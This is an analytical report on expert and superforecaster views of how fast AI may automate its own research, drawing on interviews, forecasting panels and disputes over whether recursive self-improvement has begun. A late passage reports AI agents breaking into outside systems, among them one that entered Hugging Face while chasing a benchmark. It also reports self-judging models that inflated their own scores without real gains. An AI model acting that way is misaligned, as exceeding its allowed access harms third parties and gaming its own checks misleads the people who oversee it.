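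Researchers made the same distinction before AI coding agents became common. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. He asked about their work and how much of it AI might automate within five years. All eight expected automation in that period to concentrate on tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

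Six of the researchers stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are vital, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time, while engineering and debugging take up much of the day. Automating engineering and debugging, the easier part, might therefore remove half of a researcher's hours and leave her with the decisions the project depends on. That could change her working life a great deal, but by Amdahl's law it would at most double her speed.

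The eight disagreed about how far even this would go by 2029. Two expected AI agents to write the code and run the experiments from plain-language instructions. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two were more pessimistic, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

One of Owen's participants doubted that execution can be separated from ideas. This person argued that when nobody has done something before, a researcher learns what decisions it involves by writing the code, and so knows where to look when something goes wrong. If so, the researcher who gives her four days of programming to an AI system will be worse at interpreting the scores on the last day. Four participants said that people have to check unreliable code, and that this can use up the time saved.

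Owen also showed participants two test tasks and asked what it would mean if AI could do such work. The first was to replace one component of a language model with a variant that needs less computation, retrain the model and report how well it performed. Five of the eight participants thought an AI that could do this would significantly accelerate AI research. The second was to find a timing fault in code that runs on graphics chips, and six thought that ability would have the same effect. Most participants therefore agreed that such systems would significantly accelerate research, and disagreed mainly about when they would arrive and how useful partial automation would be until then.

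In a separate study, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five researchers about a hypothetical scenario in which AI R&D was already fully automated. According to Field and colleagues, the interviewers asked where AI labour would speed up progress and what would hold it back. Because the researchers were asked to assume full automation, their answers are conditional forecasts and not evidence that it will happen.

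In late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was still citing some of the obstacles that researchers had named in 2024 and 2025. According to Inc. Russia, the institute wrote to the prime minister on 30 November that AI could greatly accelerate AI development in 2027. It added that shortages of computing power and new training data might slow this, as might models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves.

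### Companies and universities

Field reports that 12 of the 21 participants who took a clear position on the path to automated research expected existing trends to continue until AI systems could match human AI researchers. Most of the rest foresaw major obstacles. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics had more varied views and more often thought that progress would require conceptual breakthroughs. One professor, however, could see no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and described much of that work as a huge search through the settings that affect how a model performs.

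Company researchers attributed the difference to what they had seen. One recalled that people inside the laboratories had watched AI improve over several two-year periods, while the arguments against further progress failed each time. Company staff also regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work, and their leaders encouraged these discussions. Another company researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of the issue than many politicians and members of the public.

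Academics described scepticism as part of their job. Their field has made large promises for decades and broken many of them, and peer review rewards people who find faults. One professor said academics take a lack of criticism as a sign that a person doesn't know enough. A doctoral student said that talking about an intelligence explosion could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discuss the idea freely.

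Participants at the companies acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for companies. The more sceptical participants added that companies answer to investors rather than reviewers, and so have a reason to exaggerate.

Outsiders should move towards the company researchers' view if those researchers are more confident because they have seen more, but discount it if the companies attract believers or reward optimism. The interviews cannot settle which explanation is right, because the two groups differ in all these respects at once. The four people who had left a leading company offer a partial check, since they have inside experience but no longer work there. Their views on the path were mixed, which suggests that inside experience does not always produce confidence. But four people is a very small sample, and doubters may be more likely to leave.

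Opinion may vary between countries too. A professor in China told the interviewers that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications that make money. Participants with European experience reported similar scepticism. Field and colleagues treat these national differences as speculative because they had only a few accounts of them.

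### Milestones, and which ones AI has passed

The interviewers asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and the most common answers were about coding. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of code without an error. One company researcher was waiting for AI systems to reach a time horizon of 40 hours, as measured by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, meaning that they could complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. This researcher assumed that the time horizon would have to double about five more times, at four months per doubling. That would put the milestone in spring 2027.

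Others wanted evidence closer to research itself. A nonprofit researcher wanted to see an AI system train a fairly small model (seven billion parameters) with very little human help or, better still, direct measurements of uplift at the leading companies. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging ideas in research areas they had not trained on.

In the August 2026 follow-up, Field lists several milestones that AI had passed "since the interviews". The first, matching the best human contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, doesn't belong on the list because one of the participants cited the recent Olympiad results during the interviews. The other examples are closer to AI research. Sakana, an AI company, built an "AI Scientist" that ran experiments and wrote workshop papers that passed peer review. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy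 built a setup in which a language model repeatedly changes the code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change.

Karpathy's setup comes close to what Owen's two optimists predicted for 2029, at least as a demonstration. It also makes a simple version of the decision at the end of an experiment, which is whether to keep a change. That decision is much easier when it depends only on a score than when a researcher must judge whether the score is misleading. Field's list does not include 40-hour tasks, a new training paradigm or good judgement about unfamiliar ideas. Outside tests on open-ended research provide more direct evidence about that kind of judgement.

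The 40-hour milestone may also be hard to confirm. Field notes that the time-horizon trend is becoming difficult to measure because tasks that take people several days are hard to assemble. More generally, a forecasting researcher in the study pointed out that the more concrete a threshold for government action is, the less closely it tracks the danger of an intelligence explosion. For example, an Olympiad medal is easy to verify but is weak evidence of whether AI can run a laboratory.

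### Whether new data could settle the disagreement

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop over a day and a half for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier. These two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds. In their report on the workshop, Toner and colleagues doubt that better measurements would bring the two sides together.

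In one picture, AI makes the whole research process 20% more productive at first, then ten times, then a hundred times, and each gain helps bring about the next. A second picture begins the same way, but the extra research effort yields too little, and capabilities level off even as AI does more of the work. A third applies Amdahl's law to the whole field. AI never learns to do certain essential tasks, so research moves only as fast as the people who do them. The fourth is the expanding pie described in the first section.

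In all of these scenarios, AI first takes over some of the work and researchers get more done. So when a company reports that its engineers are producing much more code, that is a result nearly everyone at the workshop would have expected.

Each side can also explain facts that seem to favour the other. Models in 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress could blame poor software tools that someone would soon improve. Similarly, the growing share of tasks that AI can do may mean that the remaining tasks will follow, or only that AI is working through the ones that are easy to describe and check. One successful machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes work that would have taken him hours.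 Both sides could accept his account and still disagree about whether AI would soon be able to do the rest of his tasks.

Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. They still recommend collecting more data, and some of the indicators they propose would distinguish between the pictures better than coding output does. If a company gave a growing share of its computing power to experiments designed by AI, it would presumably trust AI's judgement as well as its code. If researchers kept moving to new kinds of work that AI could not do, that would support the expanding pie picture. But companies treat much of this information as proprietary, and they may become more secretive, since 12 of Field and colleagues' participants said that releasing a model capable of AI research could help competitors.

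In November 2026 METR published the kind of evidence the workshop had asked for. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate has a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

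According to thezvi, the report led many readers to forecast earlier dates. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the workshop report, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which barely reaches the bottom of METR's range. thezvi had already expected something similar and made only minor adjustments. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones also changed little, complaining that the report "is missing too much".

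Toner and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic if they meant that data would change nobody's mind, but their main point holds up well. METR's finding is evidence about how fast research is going now, whereas the two sides disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks would have been the most useful part for that question. Sceptics can also reply that well-specified tests measure the kind of task they always expected AI to master.

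Another disagreement at the workshop may be easier to resolve. Some participants thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field, or would have to wait for slow trial and error in fields such as biomedicine. Researchers can measure how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar task, whether this falls as AI does more of the research, and how well skills learned in simulation carry over to real work. If AI systems still need a lot of new data, large effects elsewhere could come some time after the automation of AI companies, and governments could use that time to respond.

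## Probability forecasts from expert panels and superforecasters

A researcher who calls an intelligence explosion unlikely in an interview may mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance. Organizers of forecasting panels ask for a number, and try to define the event precisely enough that someone can check the answer later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, has run two such projects relevant to AI research: a small pilot study with METR in 2025, and a large panel that has been answering questions about AI since June 2025.

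Both projects compare specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record is mostly in geopolitics, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to AI.

### Six years of progress in two

The pilot had ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR (2025) warns that the eight do not represent AI experts in general.

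The participants estimated the probability that AI progress will roughly triple in speed. This would require a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Effective compute combines increases in computing power and improvements in methods into one number. The gain from an old model to a new one is the factor by which the old model's developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the new model with the methods of their own day. The definition allows them about three months to adapt those methods to a larger scale. If the new model used twice as much computing power, and its methods needed only half as much for the same performance, the gain is fourfold.

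These gains multiply from year to year. If effective compute grew tenfold in each of the six years, for example, the total gain would be a millionfold, and matching it in two years would take a thousandfold gain each year. "Three times as fast" therefore means a normal year's gain every four months, which over a year comes to much more than three times the normal gain.

The deadline makes the question stricter than it looks. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. If progress kept its old pace until AI overtook human researchers at the end of 2027, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028 alone. A forecaster could expect automated research to triple the pace of progress and still answer "unlikely" because the speedup would come too late.

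The question also does not specify a cause, so a huge increase in spending on chips would count as much as research by AI systems. Both groups, however, thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply. They thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

No one can measure effective compute directly, especially when two models differ so much that no single test suits both. METR's solution was a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Even so, participants' written explanations suggested that some had understood the concepts differently.

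### What the superforecasters' 18% implies

The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The participants then forecast it again, this time assuming that evaluations had shown AI systems doing better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median rose only to 20.5%.

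Suppose one person held both of the superforecasters' figures, giving acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if AI passes the test of beating researchers at month-long projects. She could give AI at most an 8/18, or about 44%, chance of passing, because that chance multiplied by 18% cannot exceed her overall 8%. It can be that high only if she thinks acceleration is impossible unless AI passes. If she gives acceleration a 4% chance even when AI fails, her probability of AI passing drops to about 29%.

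By the same arithmetic, an expert who gave AI an even chance of passing, and gave acceleration a 20% chance overall and a 20.5% chance if AI passed, would have to give it a 19.5% chance if AI failed. She would then believe that AI's ability to do a month of research makes almost no difference to the pace of AI progress. Probably few experts think this, and the medians don't show that any do, because a group's medians need not be consistent with each other the way one person's probabilities must be. Each forecaster in this invented group is consistent.

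| | Acceleration overall | AI passes the test | Acceleration if AI passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Forecaster B | 8% | 75% | 10% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Median | 8% | 70% | 18% |

The medians for acceleration match the superforecasters' in the pilot, yet the median probability of passing is 70%, far above the limit of 44%. This can happen because the median in each column comes from a different person. We therefore cannot infer from the pilot's figures how likely the superforecasters thought AI was to pass.

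METR concludes that learning whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration. The gap between their medians shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But the groups had only ten and eight people, so two or three changed answers could widen the gap again. METR calls the results only suggestive and some of the statistics fragile.

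Another condition was that AI systems outscore people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Both groups thought they would learn little from this because many participants already expected it by 2027. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 95% sure that AI will outscore people can raise her forecast to at most 8.4% when it does. One participant also objected that RE-Bench hardly tests novelty and open-ended planning, the abilities that many of the interviewed researchers expected AI to acquire last.

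The groups' forecasts diverged again under a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed even more about the consequences. The pilot included four extreme events, among them a doubling or halving of world energy use within one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each of the four, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work,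 had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

### A share of the panel, reported as a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger panel, known as LEAP. Its 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy answer a new set of questions, or "wave", about once a month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. For most quantities, panelists give low, middle and high estimates, so the institute can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Each accounts for about half of the total variation.

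In LEAP's first three waves, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, whereas in Field and colleagues' interviews, company researchers saw a clearer path to automated research than academics did. The results may differ because LEAP's industry group includes people outside the leading laboratories, and because many of LEAP's questions are about outcomes such as electricity use, which laboratory staff may be little better at forecasting than other experts.

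The first wave included a question about the general pace of progress. Panelists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories that people run.
- With moderate progress, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days.
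- With rapid progress, "autonomous researchers" can reduce years of research to months, weeks or days, and no freelance programmer can outperform AI.

The rapid scenario comes close to describing automated AI research, but it also includes prize-worthy novels and household robots that can fix plumbing. A panelist who expected automated research but clumsy robots would have to choose the closest scenario.

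The survey asked LEAP panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they described these figures as the average expert's probability that each scenario would be the closest match, which the panelists had not given.

A forecaster's estimate of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" can differ from her own probability of rapid progress. For example, one forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 90 of 100 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 20% of 90 plus 80% of 10, which is 26. A second forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 26 panelists to be impressed enough to call it rapid. Both should answer 26%,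 although her probability of rapid progress is 20% and his is zero.

Even her answer depends on how the institute scores it. An estimate of 26 minimizes her expected squared error. If the institute scored the absolute error, she would do better to answer 10, the most likely result.

Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it there in detail. The blogger argued that many panelists probably misread the question too, since the scenarios filled more than three pages and no reminder followed them. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. The published average therefore probably mixes predicted shares with ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

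The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. In the exchange with titotal, the institute's researchers defended the form of the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a panel vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of them, added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, but recommended asking people directly what they believe and adding separate questions that the institute can score.

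That would be a clear improvement. The 23% may well overstate the experts' belief in rapid progress. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects a few panelists to choose it anyway should predict a share above her own probability, as the first forecaster in the example does. If the 23% is too high, correcting it strengthens the institute's claim that its experts expect slower progress than the heads of the AI companies, who speak of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

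Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress, such as robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less could still choose it as the best match. But reading three ambitious descriptions may have raised their idea of normal progress, and the answers give no way to measure that effect.

### The wave about AI research

LEAP's fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. It aimed to forecast how AI might speed up its own development, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The main questions address this indirectly, through coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, so an answer to any one of them is by itself weak evidence of how much of the research AI will do.

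The coding question comes closest to this report's topic. Panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing.

The experts' error is smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the institute's post. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts had in effect predicted two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. When they made their forecasts, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those models combined. The experts still badly underestimated the pace, but a jump of three or four problems on one short test is weak evidence about AI's general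 progress. The experts also disagreed with one another and with other forecasters, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

Panelists predicted what share of new employees at the 15 top technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023 but had fallen to about 7% when they answered. The median expert expected it to stay near that level, reaching 7.8% by the end of 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%. Some panelists said companies may need fewer beginners if AI systems take over the simpler engineering tasks. Others pointed to the wider economy or outsourcing, so a low share would not show that AI was doing the work.

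The leading AI companies were worth about $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert predicted $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. The 2030 forecast implies growth of about 7% a year, which is hard to reconcile with an expectation that AI systems will soon replace most of a company's researchers. The forecast is also very uncertain, since the median expert gave a 25% chance that the figure would reach $21 million as early as 2026. Share prices would affect value per employee as much as automation does, and several panelists suspected a bubble.

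A more specific question was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Experts gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032, superforecasters by the end of 2033 and the public by the end of 2031. All three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such companies would show that AI can replace large teams in some kinds of business, though not necessarily in AI research, which also needs huge numbers of chips.

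The last question was about those chips. Very large data centres had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024, and the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. More capacity would let laboratories run more experiments at once, but companies also need it to serve customers, and the forecast covers both uses.

### AGI by 2050, on two conditions

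The most quoted LEAP dates come from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median year for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. AI researcher is one of those occupations, so a system that met the definition could do most of an AI researcher's work. It might still leave up to a tenth of the tasks to people, and if those included choosing what to work on, AI research would not be fully automated. As with HLMI, AI could automate AI research long before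 it met the whole definition.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% in both groups. Panelists then named dates on the assumption that this would happen, and the median expert's were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

Removing the assumption makes the dates later. If one person held the experts' median answers, her overall probability of AGI would be 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 (80% of each conditional figure). It would reach 50% in the late 2050s. As with the pilot, the medians may come from different people, so these figures are an illustration and not the panel's forecast.

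The event is again a vote, but this time panelists gave a probability and the institute reported it as one. A majority might not declare AGI until years after the first system met the definition, or might declare it early. Such a delay could help explain why LEAP's experts gave a later date than the published researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. In the 2023 survey, those researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task, including physical work, by 2047. In the December 2024 survey, the year was 2042. The high bar of the 90th percentile and the choice of people surveyed could also contribute to the difference.

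The same wave also asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a forecast that can be tested much sooner. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

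The experts' forecast for an eight-hour time horizon is hard to reconcile with their forecast for the end of 2026. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by then requires the time horizon to double about every seven months. If that pace continued, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert gave eight hours an even chance only by 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take between two and three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow abruptly, or they may have answered each question with a date that sounded reasonable. The public said 2037. Superforecasters said 2028, which is earlier than the experts' date and contrary to LEAP's usual pattern.

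On average, panelists' expectations of AI's impact rose slightly in the nine months after the first wave. Both waves asked them to compare AI's expected impact by 2040 with that of past technologies on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

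### Assuming rapid progress

The ninth wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it also included a question on when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

In the tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panelists predicted the effects of slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. The forecast for life expectancy in the United States by 2100 was 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress.

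The economic forecasts are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. Given rapid AI progress, the median expert expected 5% growth in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. If "rapid" means what it meant in the first wave, these experts were assuming AI systems that can do years of research in weeks, and they still expected growth to little more than double. They may doubt that faster research quickly leads to faster growth, since new drugs must still be tested and factories built. A forecaster could therefore accept the whole argument for an explosion inside AI laboratories and still give the same answer.

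### How the forecasts have turned out

So far, the Forecasting Research Institute's panels have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The institute reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's account of the LEAP coding forecast.

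These misses are a good reason to suspect that the panels' benchmark forecasts are too cautious, because they all underestimated progress and they come from different years and kinds of test. A single early result wouldn't prove a forecaster wrong, since events given a 2.3% chance should sometimes happen and half of median forecasts should turn out too low. The misses are a weaker reason to move the AGI date, because AI may reach high scores early without being able to do whole jobs.

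One forecast erred in the opposite direction. In 2025 Active Site, a research group, ran a randomized trial to test whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that many of the experts and superforecasters who predicted the result beforehand expected a larger effect than the trial found. These results are consistent with forecasters underestimating what AI can do on a test and overestimating how much that helps people at work, but one trial is not enough to establish that they overestimate the help.

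The institute also tests whether AI systems can forecast as well as superforecasters, using a benchmark called ForecastBench. In the fifth LEAP wave, published in February 2026, it asked when AI would beat them. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary omitted important qualifications in the full report. When the institute later announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment manages the superforecasters and has an interest in their reputation, but this objection is sound, because new models are being compared with old human forecasts and the statistical adjustment for that gap becomes less reliable over time.

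## Disagreement over whether self-improvement has already begun

Forecasting panels mostly treat self-improving AI as a future development. The October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews also let its 103 respondents answer that recursive self-improvement already exists. According to Playtech, 26.2% chose that answer, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The other 15 respondents presumably thought it was more than 25 years away or had no opinion.

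The 26.2% amounts to 27 people. If Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the sampling error would be about 8.5 percentage points either way, so the share among all AI researchers could plausibly be between 18% and 35%. The uncertainty is larger than that because it is unclear how Cybernews found the respondents. They had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, and answered online between 1 and 9 October. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, another press account, gives the number of invitations or the response rate. About 44% of the respondents came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Probably few of the respondents had seen how those companies use AI internally.

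The two accounts also word the question differently. Playtech describes a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with reduced human intervention. Alliancy specifies "minimal" human intervention, and reports that a quarter of respondents think this is already possible, rather than that it already exists. A company that had halved the human work in its research would meet the "reduced" standard but fall far short of the "minimal" one.

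Playtech's wording alone leaves room for disagreement. A researcher who focuses on "contributes" may answer "already", while one who focuses on the requirement that the new version continue the process may answer "in ten years".

In the same poll, 23 people (22.3%) said that AGI exists, four fewer than said self-improvement exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. If everyone answered both questions, at least four respondents believe that AI can improve itself but is not yet generally intelligent. Popular accounts usually put the two events in the opposite order. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, for example, describes AGI as the point where a system could recursively improve itself. Four people are too few to show what the field thinks, but the result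 makes sense if some respondents took self-improvement to mean something fairly modest.

### What company leaders have said

Some of the boldest public claims use the word "singularity" instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast published on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only at the "foothills", according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026).

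It is hard to tell what these statements imply about AI research, because "singularity" has at least two meanings. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* describes it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, while Live Science describes it as the threshold beyond which people cannot predict or control technology. In 1993, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge similarly wrote of a point where "our old models must be discarded" (quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Acceleration and unpredictability need not occur together, since technology could become unpredictable while people still did all the research, and AI could speed up its own development at a steady, predictable rate.

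When Forbes asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether he thought the singularity had arrived, he replied "No, and nor does Altman", and pointed out that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. Other executives have made similar claims about AGI. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

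Anthropic's statements are more specific, and at first they seem to contradict each other. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'" but have reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* In mid-2026 the company wrote that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

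AI improved over those eleven months, so Anthropic may have changed its assessment. But the statements are also compatible, since a process can start long before anyone achieves the end result. Clark's "bits of the next AI" could describe the same activity as Amodei's "starting to happen". OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, helped to create itself. That claim is compatible with all three statements, because "helped" could mean any amount of help.

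In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, defines recursive self-improvement as a compounding loop. The group says this property is "now emerging" in the leading companies because their systems automate growing portions of the development process. This automation could lead to a compounding loop, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

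People may confuse AI assistance with recursive self-improvement partly because of how the second term became popular. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, "recursive self-improvement" spread on social media after Anthropic published a report on how much AI had raised the output of its software engineers. Many people therefore first saw the phrase alongside productivity figures, which measure how much AI helps engineers.

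### The case that it has not begun

The German magazine Der Spiegel interviewed Zitong Yang in June 2026, when he was about to join OpenAI. He had written his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, and he thought that self-improvement still depended on people (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*).

One of Yang's two reasons is that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. A truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would divide that into smaller tasks by itself. Yang said that today's models cannot do this.

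His other reason is that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Developers at Anthropic have AI write most of their code, but according to Schlak they have to check it line by line. If a system can't tell whether a change helped, it may keep a bad change and build on it, or the loop may stop after one round. Yang called verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems".

In experiments, some AI systems have seemed to improve when judged only by their internal scores, without getting better at their tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of research on self-improving systems, describes a study in which a model judged its own outputs and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden set of answers stayed the same. The review also cites a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests, but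 the robot never succeeded at the task it was supposed to learn.

Other observers report a similar division of labour at the companies. Axios writes that people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computing infrastructure. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), from the policy research institute RAND, finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies may have systems that they have not described in public.

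Some of the evidence on the other side concerns control of AI systems and reveals little about self-improvement. Musk cited recent incidents in which AI systems had broken into outside computer systems. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that one such break-in was due to "incompetence on both sides", because nobody had properly isolated the AI system during the test. TechCentral adds that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was pursuing a benchmark that people had set. The incident is alarming, but the agent did not choose its own goal or build a successor.

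### Testing for a better improver

Even when an AI system produces a better successor, it is hard to show that the successor is better at making improvements. Suppose an AI research system raises a model's test score from 50 to 60, and its successor then raises the score from 60 to 68. The successor added fewer points, so it may be a worse researcher, or it may be a better one working on a model whose easy flaws had already been fixed.

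Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test". Researchers give the old and new versions the same starting model and the same computing budget, then compare the models they produce. If the old version raises the starting model's score from 50 to 60 and the new version raises it from 50 to 64, the new version is better at improving models on this task. To show that the process compounds, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

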